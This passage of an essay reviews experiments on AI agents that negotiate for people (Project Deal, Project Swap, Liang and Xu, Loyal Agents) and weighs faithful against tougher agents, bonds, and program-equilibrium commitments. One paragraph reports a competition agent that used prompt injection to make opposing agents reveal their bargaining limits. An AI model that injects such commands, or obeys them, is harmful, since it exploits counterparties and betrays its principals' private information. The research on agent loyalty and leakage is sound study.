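In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the results. Each employee got $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate, and their answers shaped the agent's instructions. The agents then bargained on the company's Slack without consulting anyone. In the main run they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

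Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Some people had asked Claude to bargain aggressively, including one who told it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first".

| | Estimated effect on price | p-value |
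|---|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku, when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Opus instead of Haiku, when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Aggressive instructions, when selling | +$0.95 | 0.275 |
| Aggressive instructions, when buying | +$0.56 | 0.778 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were none, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. By that standard, the stronger model got significantly better prices, but aggressive instructions had no significant effect on price or on whether an item sold. The stronger model's advantage was substantial, since the median item sold for $12. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had asked for about $26 more to begin with. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was the $0.95 shown in the table.

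Aggressive instructions may still have helped. The p-values imply a margin of error of roughly $1.70 either way for sellers and $3.90 for buyers, so the instructions could have been worth about as much as the stronger model. Also, people chose their own instructions, while Anthropic assigned the models at random, so aggressive sellers may have owned different things from other sellers.

### Is a high asking price a distortion?

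A high asking price distorts what the principal wants only if the agent treats it as a limit and refuses lower offers that the principal would accept. Otherwise, the price may reflect the value of what the principal owns, or it may be an opening offer that the agent is free to lower, which is a matter of negotiating style.

In Project Deal, sellers gave both an asking price and a minimum price, and only the minimum was a limit. A seller who wanted to distort her agent's objective would have overstated her minimum. Nobody recorded the lowest price each seller would really have accepted, so we can't tell from the data who did this.

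Anthropic's way of allowing for asking prices could also hide a gain from distortion, because it measured how much of the gap between a seller's stated minimum and her asking price the agent captured. Suppose a seller would sell a lamp for anything above $10. If she gives $10 as her minimum and asks for $30, her agent might sell it for $20. If she instead claims a minimum of $20 and asks for $40, her agent might get $30. The false minimum earned her $10 more, but the agent captured half the gap in both cases, so the comparison shows no effect.

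The other agents had no reliable way to learn a seller's instructions, so premise 2 failed. They saw her listing and her agent's messages, which might reveal an aggressive tone but couldn't prove that the agent would refuse a lower price. Premise 3 held unusually well, because nobody could change an agent's instructions once trading began.

The stronger model sometimes set higher asking prices without being told to. Selling a lab-grown ruby for the same owner, Opus asked $60 and several buyers bid the price up to $65, while Haiku asked $40 and a buyer talked it down to $35. A user can therefore get a tougher opening just by choosing a stronger model.

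Participants hardly noticed which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. This matters for the claim that competition will drive out faithful agents, because people can switch to agents that earn more only if they can tell which ones do.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) reported a more controlled experiment, in which employees at six offices swapped books through their agents. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. Anthropic set the instructions itself this time, so the result can't be due to which people chose to be aggressive.

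The book market also showed that an agent can be far from faithful without any deliberate distortion. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books matched its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Anthropic found the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their users, and less because of how they traded. A user in this position might gain more from describing her tastes more fully than from making her agent tougher.

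### Warmth and dominance

A much larger experiment used the same model for every agent but varied the instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. Each agent met every other agent, in about 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario, a buyer and seller haggled over a chair. Two others, between a landlord and tenant and between a recruiter and job candidate, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

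All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A larger model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests).

Warm agents reached deals more often than cold agents. In the scenarios with several issues, they earned more across all negotiations but less per completed deal. Dominant agents earned more per completed deal, though the two sides together gained less. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of dominance on how often agents reached a deal.

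Earnings per completed deal can make a tough agent look better than it is, because they leave out negotiations that end without a deal. In the van sale, the tough buyer's agent would have to reach a deal in more than 71% of its negotiations to earn more in total than a faithful agent that reached a deal every time.

Dominance in this competition was mainly a negotiating style. A participant could have written a false limit into the instructions, but the scores don't distinguish agents that would refuse a good final offer from agents that only sounded firm. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways.

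The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection. It put commands in its messages that got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever they offered less than those positions allowed. This tactic exploited a security weakness and didn't require a commitment. The other agents rated it among the worst to deal with, which lowered its overall ranking.

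The agent with the best overall results planned at length before negotiating and protected its plans from the other side. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of its competitors. In commitment theory, a principal with a real limit benefits from letting the other side see it. That benefit was smaller here because the agents had no way to prove what their instructions were, and they could lose a lot if an opponent learned the worst deal they would accept.

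### Differences between the people giving instructions

Instructions seem to affect the results agents get. In an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), reported in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people wrote instructions for agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated with each other. If instructions mattered little, agents running on the same model should get similar results whoever they represent.

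Imas and colleagues found that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affected how well their agents did, which Anthropic notes is somewhat at odds with Project Deal. One possible reason is that participants in the Imas study wrote the instructions themselves. In Project Deal, people answered interview questions and Anthropic set the instructions, which may have removed some of the differences between participants.

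The wide variation shows that instructions can change results even when the model stays the same, though it doesn't show that tough instructions work better. Project Deal is therefore weak evidence that a principal's choices don't matter, and a seller learns little about an agent's behaviour from the model's name alone.

### Choosing a model as a strategic move

A principal can also make her agent tougher by choosing a different model. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) treats this choice as a game between two principals, Alice and Bob, who know how well the available models do against each other and choose at the same time. The paper uses a large set of records of 13 language models bargaining, trading and persuading one another. The game resembles the first stage of a delegation game, except that the principals choose models instead of objectives.

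A regulator sets the rules of the market before Alice and Bob choose their models. In one example, four models are available and the regulator picks the rules that lead to the fairest result, which gives Alice 0.49 and Bob 0.50. Alice then releases a fifth model. Under the existing rules she would use it and the result would be less fair, so the regulator switches to other rules. Neither Alice nor Bob uses the new model under the new rules, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

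The new model helps Alice even though nobody uses it, much as Schelling's delegate helps Row without ever making the damaging reply. Alice, however, influences the regulator rather than her rival. Shapira and colleagues simulated more than 50,000 such games. In about a third of the cases where an extra model helped one principal and hurt the other, neither principal used it.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that models from different companies divide the gains very differently even with the same kind of instructions. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, the buyer knows whether demand is high or low and the seller doesn't. They bargain over a quantity and a payment, taking turns making offers for up to ten rounds.

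When the same model played both sides, buyers got about 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. When each company's top model faced the others' top models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best. It opened by claiming 82–92% of the gains and on average kept 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller.

Among models from the same company, the stronger one did better. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept about 65% of the gains when it sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini kept about 48% when it sold to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also held out longer as a seller. But capability did not predict the winner between models from different companies, so Project Deal's result for two Claude models may not apply to a market with several providers. Liang and Xu expect the rankings to change as companies update their models.

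All these agents had instructions to pursue their own side's profit, so Gemini's success doesn't show that an agent with a distorted objective gets better results. But a principal who wants a tough negotiator may not care much whether the toughness comes from her instructions or from the model's training.

### An agent more patient than its principal

Liang and Xu come closest to testing a distorted objective when they vary the agents' patience. Each agent's instructions include a discount factor, such as 0.9 if each round of delay costs 10% of the profit, or 0.7 if it costs 30%. If a principal really loses 30% a round but tells her agent that she loses only 10%, the agent has a distorted objective that makes it tougher, and it will turn down offers that she would rather take.

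The experiment also meets the argument's first three premises. Each agent's instructions include both sides' discount factors, and nobody changes them during the talks.

A simpler game, in which two agents take turns proposing how to divide $100, shows why false patience should pay. Let *a* be the first agent's discount factor and *b* the second's. Let *x* be the share the first agent keeps when it makes the offer, and *y* the share the second keeps when it does. If the second agent refuses an offer, it can claim *y* one round later, which is worth *by* now. The first agent therefore offers it exactly *by* and keeps the rest. The same reasoning applies with the roles swapped, so

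*x* = 1 − *by* and *y* = 1 − *ax*.

Solving the pair of equations gives *x* = (1 − *b*)/(1 − *ab*). Suppose the second agent's factor is 0.9. If the first principal's real factor is 0.7 and her agent is faithful, it gets about $27 when it makes the first offer. If she tells it her factor is 0.9, it gets about $53. In theory the two agents agree at once, so she gets the extra money without waiting.

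In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the more patient side got a larger share of the gains, as theory predicts, but the effect was smaller than predicted. Buyers got 71% of the gains when their discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40% when the factors were reversed. Theory predicts 91% and 13%, so the actual difference of 31 percentage points was about 40% of the predicted 78. Patience explained far more of the division than anything else the researchers varied in that part of the study, but most of the variation between individual negotiations remained unexplained.

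Liang and Xu then asked which discount factor a principal should give her agent when the other side's factor is 0.9. They compared 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and valued each result using the principal's real discount factor. The table shows how many of the nine models had their highest average earnings with each factor.

| Principal's role and real discount factor | Softer agent | Faithful agent | Tougher agent |
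|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, 0.9 | 0 | 9 | not tested |
| Buyer, 0.9 | 5 | 4 | not tested |
| Seller, 0.7 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Buyer, 0.7 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The first row gives only limited support for faithful agents because 0.9 was the highest factor in the comparison. It shows that softer agents did worse for these sellers, but not whether a factor of 0.95 would have done better. When the real factor was 0.7, the comparison included a tougher agent, which earned more than the faithful one for sellers with seven of the nine models. This is the most direct evidence from these experiments that a distorted objective can benefit an AI agent's principal when the other side knows about it.

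The evidence for buyers is mixed. When the principal's real factor was 0.9, five models did better with a softer agent. GPT-5-mini, for example, gained $234 from an agent with a factor of 0.7. When the real factor was 0.7, only three models did better with a tougher agent.

Delay is probably part of the reason. The agents took about three rounds to agree, while theory predicts one or two. When the seller's discount factor was 0.9, negotiations averaged 3.39 rounds if the buyer's factor was also 0.9 and 3.09 if it was 0.7. The extra 0.3 rounds reduce profit by about 10% for a buyer who really loses 30% a round. A patient agent has to win her a noticeably larger share to make up for this loss.

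The possible gains were also modest. The best contract would have earned the two firms together about $2,160 when demand was high and $960 when it was low. By choosing the best setting in each condition instead of a faithful one, principals with a real factor of 0.7 gained an average of $67 as sellers and $41 as buyers. These figures probably overstate what a principal choosing in advance would gain, because Liang and Xu picked the best setting after seeing the results.

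Some agents did not reliably follow a simple limit. Every agent had instructions to reject contracts that would lose its side money. In the main set of negotiations, the top models never broke this rule, but 36% of GPT-4o-mini negotiations ended in a loss for one side. Many of these failures happened because agents miscalculated what uncertain demand was worth, which is harder than comparing an offer with a fixed price. Still, every agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition used GPT-4o-mini, which they chose because it followed instructions better than the other OpenAI models in their pilot tests. Their results may be weak evidence of how toughness would work for agents that can reliably stick to a limit.

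### How the other side reacts

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) that AI agents may give way even when it is not in their interest.

In their experiment, two agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. Each agent had private priorities, but in some negotiations one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. This should have helped the agent that received it, because a seller who knows that the buyer badly wants fast delivery can offer it in return for a higher price.

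But when only the seller received the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had one. The informed agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the other side's priorities early on, but they then conceded on those priorities without reliably asking for enough in return. Requiring agents to plan what they would give and ask for before each offer did not make the final agreements more efficient.

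Cosentino and colleagues told the agents about real preferences, not distorted ones, so this experiment does not test toughness. It does suggest how these agents might react to toughness. If an agent concedes whatever it believes the other side wants, a principal could gain by giving her own agent more demanding preferences and making them known. A faithful agent could get the same concessions by claiming to have such preferences.

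Final agreements also depended much more on the first price anyone proposed than on what the agents were told to value. A faithful agent can open with an extreme price and still accept a reasonable one later. Against opponents like these, its principal could gain from a tough opening without setting a rigid limit that might lose her a good deal.

People react differently. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 participants set prices for competing firms in a repeated game where the cheaper firm got all the customers. Of these, 100 could hand their pricing to an algorithm but couldn't take it back until the game ended. The algorithm charged 4, the price that maximized the firms' joint profit. If the rival undercut it, the algorithm charged 1 until both firms had charged 1 in the same round, and then returned to 4.

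The algorithm's goal was the firm's long-run profit, so its objective was faithful. By choosing it, a participant committed to a strategy. These were a firm's average profits per round:

| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival sets its own prices |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 120 | 57 |
| Firm sets its own prices | 95 | 50 |

On average, the algorithm earned more whatever the rival did. Yet participants chose it only 53% of the time, and less often as the session went on. The rivals' behaviour helps explain why. In about a third of the markets with one algorithm and one person, the person repeatedly undercut the algorithm and then charged 1 to restore the higher price. This strategy earns the person 105 a round and the algorithm's user 15, whereas matching the algorithm's price would earn the person 120. Normann and colleagues conclude that these participants wanted to beat their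 opponent, much as the managers in Berlin accepted a small loss to impose a larger one.

Nobody told participants whether their rival had delegated to the algorithm, but they could often work it out. On average, they put the chance that the rival had delegated at 81% when it had and 38% when it had not. In another version, where users could override the algorithm's suggestions, the averages were 59% and 46%. This suggests that rivals can recognise a fixed strategy from how it plays if they already know what to look for, but that this is harder when a person can override it.

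Letting people override the algorithm also made it more popular but less profitable. When both firms used it, each earned 69 a round if people could override it and 120 if they could not. Preventing overrides helped both firms because it kept them cooperating.

A faithful agent's success may also benefit the people it deals with. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three and could let an AI delegate act for them. The delegate proposed better trades than people did, which raised the gains of the players who were not using it by 21.6%. The researchers did not vary the delegate's objective.

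### The missing test

None of these experiments varies both an agent's objective and whether the other side can verify it. Liang and Xu always disclosed each agent's patience to the other side. They say that undisclosed patience remains untested, and they leave to future work the game in which both principals choose their agents' patience. In Project Deal and the negotiation competition, instructions instead stayed private, and nobody could prove anything about them.

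To run such a test on the van sale, a researcher would compare four buyer's agents. One is faithful and makes no claims. Another is faithful but falsely claims to have a $13,000 limit. The other two really have the limit, but the seller's agent can verify it for only one of them. The results should depend on how the seller's agent reacts to pressure. The figures are the buyer's gains.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent maximises its own gain and expects bluffs | Seller's agent believes every claim | Seller's agent refuses to reward toughness |
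|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, makes no claim | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Faithful, falsely claims a limit | $5,000 | $7,000 | $5,000 |
| Has a real limit, unverified | $0 | $7,000 | $0 |
| Has a real limit, verified | $7,000 | $7,000 | $0 |

The argument against faithful agents holds only if sellers are of the first kind. The car-sale agents behaved somewhat like the believing sellers, against whom a bluff works as well as a real limit. Many of the people in the pricing experiment behaved like those who punish a committed rival.

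The test should include some sellers who really need more than $13,000, because otherwise a rigid limit looks safer than it is. It should also count failed negotiations as zero rather than leave them out. Cost is not a serious obstacle, since Liang and Xu ran 540 new negotiations just to add one more combination of discount factors.

To test the claim that faithful agents will disappear, researchers would also need to let both principals choose which kind of agent to use. They could measure what each kind earns against every other kind and compute the equilibrium, as Shapira and colleagues did for models. The result would depend on which limits were available, as it did when two agents divided $100.

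## Can an agent commit while staying faithful to the person it represents?

Suppose a woman selling a bicycle would accept anything above $60, but tells her AI agent to refuse any offer below $80. One buyer values the bicycle at $90. If neither agent had a limit, they would settle halfway between $60 and $90, at $75. If the buyer's agent knows that the seller's limit is real, it pays $80, so the limit earns her an extra $5. But if another buyer can pay at most $70, the limit loses her the sale. Whether her agent was faithful to her in refusing the $70 depends on what "faithful" means.

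### Three readings of "faithful"

So far, "faithful" has meant pursuing the principal's preferences over outcomes. The seller prefers $70 to an unsold bicycle, so an agent that mirrors her preferences accepts that price.

Intent alignment is a different standard, which Christiano defined as trying to do what the principal wants. The seller wanted her agent to refuse $70, so an agent that refuses for that reason is intent-aligned.

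In a third sense of "faithful," an agent follows its principal's latest wish. It refuses a $70 offer until she hears about it and tells the agent to accept.

| The agent | If nobody can reach the seller | If she hears of the $70 offer and says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors her preferences over outcomes | Accepts | Accepts |
| Does what she wants it to do | Refuses | Depends on which of her wishes counts |
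| Follows her latest wish | Refuses | Accepts |

Christiano's definition doesn't settle the case where the seller wants different things at different times. For example, she may tell the agent on Monday to hold out for $80 even if she begs it on Tuesday to give in.

The argument about tougher agents counts against an agent that mirrors the seller's preferences, because she can earn more with one that refuses low offers. It also counts against an agent that follows her latest wish, since a buyer can hold out until she changes her mind. But it does not refute intent alignment. If refusing low offers earns her more, she will want her agent to refuse them, and an intent-aligned agent will do so.

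This defence depends on how she makes the agent tough. If she explains her strategy and asks the agent to hold out for $80, it is trying to do what she wants. If she has it trained to value the bicycle at $80, it refuses lower offers because of a goal that isn't hers. Both agents would refuse $70, but if the frame then cracks and she would be glad to get $30, the agent that understands her strategy can see that the limit no longer serves its purpose, while the other keeps refusing anything below $80.

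Calling these agents intent-aligned doesn't change the outcomes. The first buyer still pays $80 instead of $75, and two intent-aligned agents with incompatible limits still fail to agree, so intent alignment doesn't protect the other side. But the original claim was that competition would push people to give up agents that try to do what they want. On this reading, people keep such agents, and the harm comes from what they ask the agents to do.

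The seller may not need to change her agent's goals at all, if she can find another way to bind herself.

### A binding limit on the agent's authority

She could leave the agent's goals alone and restrict what it can sign. She has the marketplace's software reject any contract in her name below $80, and the buyer's agent checks that this rule is in force before the two agents negotiate. Her agent still knows she would accept $60, so it would agree to $70 if the software allowed it.

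In the quantity example, firm 1 earns as much with such a limit as with the best distorted objective. If firm 1's owner forbids her faithful agent from producing fewer than 30 units, the agent produces exactly 30, the rival produces 15, and firm 1 earns $450.

Limits can also protect faithful agents from tough ones. Suppose both owners send faithful agents and forbid them to produce fewer than 20 units. If firm 1's owner has her agent understate cost by $12, it produces 26 units. Firm 2's agent would otherwise produce less, but its limit keeps it at 20. Firm 1 then earns $364, the same as when its distortion was secret, instead of $400. No other objective or limit would earn her more than $400, because toughness raises profit only if the rival cuts output. Faithfulness on both sides is unstable when owners can change only their agents' objectives, but it is an equilibrium if they can also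 set these limits. In the van sale, limits of $15,000 on both sides would have the same effect.

There are other equilibria, though, including one in which firm 1 produces 30 units and firm 2 produces 15. If both firms set limits of 30, they would again earn nothing. So the firms would still race to commit, even if they could bind faithful agents.

As with a distorted agent, the commitment can fail because the principal may be able to lift the limit. A faithful agent even has a reason to ask her to, because she would be better off with $70 than with no sale.

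*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies a looser kind of limit, promises that others can check only afterwards. These include promises to give up certain actions. For example, if the marketplace published every completed sale, buyers would find out that the seller had taken $70 after promising not to. This would deter her only if she lost something by breaking the promise.

### Putting money at stake

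A bond imposes that cost, as the bet did in Schelling's house example. The seller deposits $20 with an escrow service and forfeits it if she sells for less than $80. A sale at $70 would leave her with $50. The bond must be at least $20, the gap between her announced limit of $80 and her true minimum of $60.

A bond changes what the seller herself prefers, while a limit on the agent's authority does not. She no longer wants to accept $70, so an agent that follows her preferences refuses it, as does one that follows her latest wish. The commitment holds even if she reads every message and can overrule the agent at any moment.

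Bonds can also keep agents faithful. In the quantity example, an owner gains at most $50 a round by distorting her agent against a faithful rival, and at most $32 if the rival's agent understates cost by $12. If both owners would forfeit $60 for sending a distorted agent, and an auditor could inspect the agents, neither would send one. But if only one owner posted such a bond, her rival could send the best distorted agent and earn $450, leaving her with $225. She would want her bond to take effect only if the rival posted one too.

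The main weakness of the bond is that the seller could evade it. She could officially charge $80 and hand back $10 in cash, so whoever holds the bond must be able to see the whole deal. The holder might also release her for a fee, as Schelling noticed. A program that destroys the money would prevent such bribes, but then nobody could waive the penalty if she had made an honest mistake.

### Reputation and keeping one's word

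Suppose the seller trades in bicycles and most of her buyers value them at $90. Refusing a final offer of $70 costs her $10 today. If later buyers hear that she refused and pay $80 instead of $75, she gains $5 on every later sale. Refusing is worthwhile if a dollar from the next sale is worth at least 67 cents to her now. In that case, a faithful agent that takes later sales into account will refuse, with no distortion of its goals.

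This works only if later buyers can connect the refusal with her, so it doesn't help someone who is selling just one bicycle. DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining leaves out reputation because only two agents interact at a time. Its conclusions about the danger of incompatible commitments therefore apply best to parties who rarely meet and whom few others observe.

A principal may also gain from an agent that others can trust. Suppose the first buyer must spend $10 on travel to collect the bicycle. The seller's agent promises to charge $75, which would leave him $5 better off after travel. Once he arrives, he has already spent the $10, so the agent could demand $85 and he would still pay rather than go home with nothing. A buyer who foresees this won't make the trip, and the seller loses the $15 she would have gained with an agent that keeps its promises.

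When the buyer is at the door, the seller would prefer $85 to the price she promised. If she has more bicycles to sell, an agent that mirrors her preferences may keep the promise to protect her later sales. If this is her only sale, the agent will break it. She then needs an agent that keeps promises for their own sake, or one that treats her earlier wish to be trusted as binding. The buyer must also know before he sets out that the agent will keep its promise, which is hard if he can't see its instructions.

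Truthful agents raise a further problem, because they can make threats in the form of promises. If an agent known for always keeping its word promises not to sell for less than $80, the buyer will believe it.

### Keeping the principal's limits secret

A faithful agent can sometimes get as good a price as a tough one by not revealing the seller's minimum. Suppose the buyer, who would pay up to $90, makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If he finds out that the seller would accept $60, he offers $60. If he knows only that three in four sellers need $80 and the rest would accept $60, then offering $60 gains him $30 a quarter of the time, or $7.50 on average, while offering $80 always gains him $10. So he offers $80, and the seller's agent accepts $20 more than her minimum.

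Language models are not naturally good at this. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease constraints while negotiating a rental. They built 10,298 test cases to measure two failures: giving away information the other side can exploit, and letting the other side's misleading claims distort a decision.

In the leakage test, each agent received a task, the facts it needed to share and some private facts. A second model that had not seen the private facts tried to reconstruct them from the agent's reply. The leakage score is the share it recovered, with more damaging facts counting up to three times as much as minor ones. A judge model also scored how far the reply advanced the principal's task without conceding bad terms.

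Huang and colleagues then trained three small models. Each model wrote several replies to the same message, and the training favoured replies with high task scores and low leakage.

| | Leakage | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 37% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 6% | 63% |
| Marin-8B, before training | 57% | 51% |
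| Marin-8B, after training | 13% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 58% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B, after training | 19% | 60% |

Simply telling a model to be loyal worked less consistently. It roughly halved Llama's leakage but barely changed Marin's, and Claude's rose slightly. The training also carried over to an opponent the models had not met, against which Qwen and Llama kept more than 80% of the reduction in leakage. When trained models did leak, they usually added a supporting detail that nobody had asked for.

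The training also helped against misleading claims. The share of decisions that Marin got right despite planted evidence rose from 52% to 80%. This resistance matters for a faithful agent because an opponent that can't learn the principal's limits may try to change the agent's mind instead.

The models did not achieve this by lying. Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each model before and after training, and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of them, at similar rates both times. They treat truthfulness as a limit on loyalty and give legal and safety obligations priority over the principal's interests. Their test cases leave out situations where the law requires disclosure, so the results do not show whether a trained agent would reveal, for example, an applicant's earlier visa refusals.

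They also didn't measure what the principals earned, because a judge scored individual replies. In the bicycle sale, secrecy helps only because most other sellers really need $80. If most would take $60, the buyer would offer $60 even to a seller whose agent revealed nothing. A binding limit doesn't depend on what other sellers would accept. Once the buyer knows that the agent can't go below $80, it doesn't matter whether he also knows the seller would take $60.

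### Cooperating only with those who do the same

The owner who posted a bond alone was exposed because the bond applied no matter what her rival did. A conditional commitment avoids this by taking effect only if the other side commits too.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, gives the example of a divorce. Each spouse does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both are aggressive. Each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. If lawyers can recognise each other's type, hiring a flexible one is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the other spouse also hires one.

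Software can carry out this kind of rule without a lawyer. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies players who submit computer programs to act for them. Each program can read the other's text before choosing a move. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by submitting a different program.

In the quantity example, suppose each owner submits a program that decides which agent to send. One program, the copy rule, sends a faithful agent if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise sends an agent that understates cost by $12. Of two simpler programs, one always sends the faithful agent and the other always sends the agent that understates cost. The table gives both firms' profits, with firm 1's first.

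| | Firm 2: copy rule | Firm 2: always faithful | Firm 2: always distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1: copy rule | $400, $400 | $448, $256 | $288, $288 |
| Firm 1: always faithful | $256, $448 | $400, $400 | $256, $448 |
| Firm 1: always distorted | $288, $288 | $448, $256 | $288, $288 |

If both owners use the copy rule, the texts match and each earns $400. If firm 1's owner changes her rule, even slightly, the texts no longer match and firm 2 sends its distorted agent. Firm 1 can then earn at most $288, whatever agent it sends. So neither owner gains by switching, and faithful agents are stable even if the firms meet only once. In this example, the copy rule also never earns an owner less than always sending the distorted agent.

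The two texts must match exactly, though, so two owners who wrote the same rule in different programming languages would end up with $288 each. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that can cooperate without facing an exact copy of itself. With a small probability, say 1%, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until the 1% chance comes up at some level and the program there cooperates. Every level above copies that move, so both programs cooperate. Against a rival that always sends a distorted agent, the program sends a faithful one 1% of the time, which costs its owner an average of 32 cents a round.

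No short text reveals how an AI agent built on a neural network will behave. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* addresses this by showing agents only a single number that measures how similar they are. It proves that this can support the same cooperative outcomes as letting the agents read each other's code. In all these schemes, the other side must still be able to verify that what it sees controls the agent.

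### How much conditional commitments can achieve

Conditional commitments can support many outcomes besides mutual faithfulness. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem showing that any payoffs the players can reach by choosing their moves independently can result from a program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least as much as he could secure if the others tried to minimize his payoff. In the proof, every player submits the same program, which plays its part in the chosen outcome if all the programs match and otherwise punishes whoever submitted a different one.

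Kalai and colleagues extend this to outcomes that require players to coordinate their random choices. In their example, two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm earns 10 if it enters alone, 1 if both enter, and nothing if it stays out. Without commitments, both enter and earn 1 each. Tennenholtz's programs can raise this to an average of about 2.8 each by having each firm enter at random. Taking turns would give each firm an average of 5, but they play only once.

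The two firms can get the same average with a lottery that neither controls. Each submits a rule that gives both firms an equal chance of being the one to enter, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move, which is to enter. If the rules match, a device adds the two numbers and keeps the fractional part of the sum. Firm 1 enters if the result is below one half, and firm 2 enters otherwise. As long as one number is random, the other firm can't change the odds. A firm that submits a different rule earns at most 1, because its rival then enters for certain. Each firm can also play without committing to anything.

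Some conditional promises can't both be kept. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both adverts. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by making each commitment respond to the other side's commitment, rather than to the resulting price or move. Each advert must then set a definite price for every advert the other shop could run.

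Contracts with human managers can make a similar range of outcomes possible. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved that if everyone can see the contracts, any Pareto optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium of the delegation game in which all threats are credible. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. One of their examples is two firms competing on quantity. The owners in the earlier quantity example earned $288 each partly because they could choose only how much weight to put on sales. With a wider choice of contracts, they could have earned $450 each, the same as under full collusion.

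A principal who makes a conditional commitment may worry that the other side won't commit. *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* (Celik and Peters) describes contracts that limit this risk. If the two sides' contracts don't agree, both are void and everyone is free to act as before.

Another approach is to use a mediator, a third party that chooses moves for everyone who delegates to it. A mediator that punishes those who stay out can hurt the people it serves, because the moves it makes for them to punish others can also leave them worse off. The mediator in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) instead guarantees those who delegate more than they would have got if none of them had delegated. With two players, delegating a move to this mediator is never worse for a player than making that move directly.

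### The same devices support threats

Most of these devices can commit a principal to a threat as firmly as to cooperation. A limit on authority or a bond can enforce either a refusal to sell below $80 or an agreement to stay faithful, and a principal can have a reputation for fairness or for walking away. Secrecy is the exception because it doesn't commit anyone to anything.

Conditional commitments are no safer. Suppose both firms in the quantity example submit the same program, under which firm 1 produces 28 units and firm 2 produces 2 if the submitted texts match, and each produces 60 if they don't. Firm 1 earns $840 and firm 2 earns $60. Firm 2's owner gains nothing by submitting something else, because firm 1 would then produce 60 units and leave her with no profit. These programs form a program equilibrium, just as the copy rule does.

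Agreements that help both sides may also hurt others. Kalai and colleagues note that when shops promise to match any competitor's price, each can do no better than charge the monopoly price. A shop has no reason to cut its price, because the others would match the cut at once and the shop would win no customers.

DiGiovanni describes a program built to exploit the other side. It demands everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in. Otherwise it insists on at least half, and fights if they disagree. An agent that cooperates easily would do badly against it.

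Even two moderate commitments can clash. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done.

The folk theorems do not solve this problem, because they do not determine which outcome the two sides should choose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use the game of chicken to show why the two sides may fail to agree. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither sees tossing a coin to decide who swerves as an improvement, even though it looks fair. Each driver also has a reason to claim to expect this, even if they don't.

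### Distortions that help both sides

Two sides that can't agree on who should get what may still agree to make conflict less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents play that leaves every principal at least as well off, no matter how the agents would have played without it.

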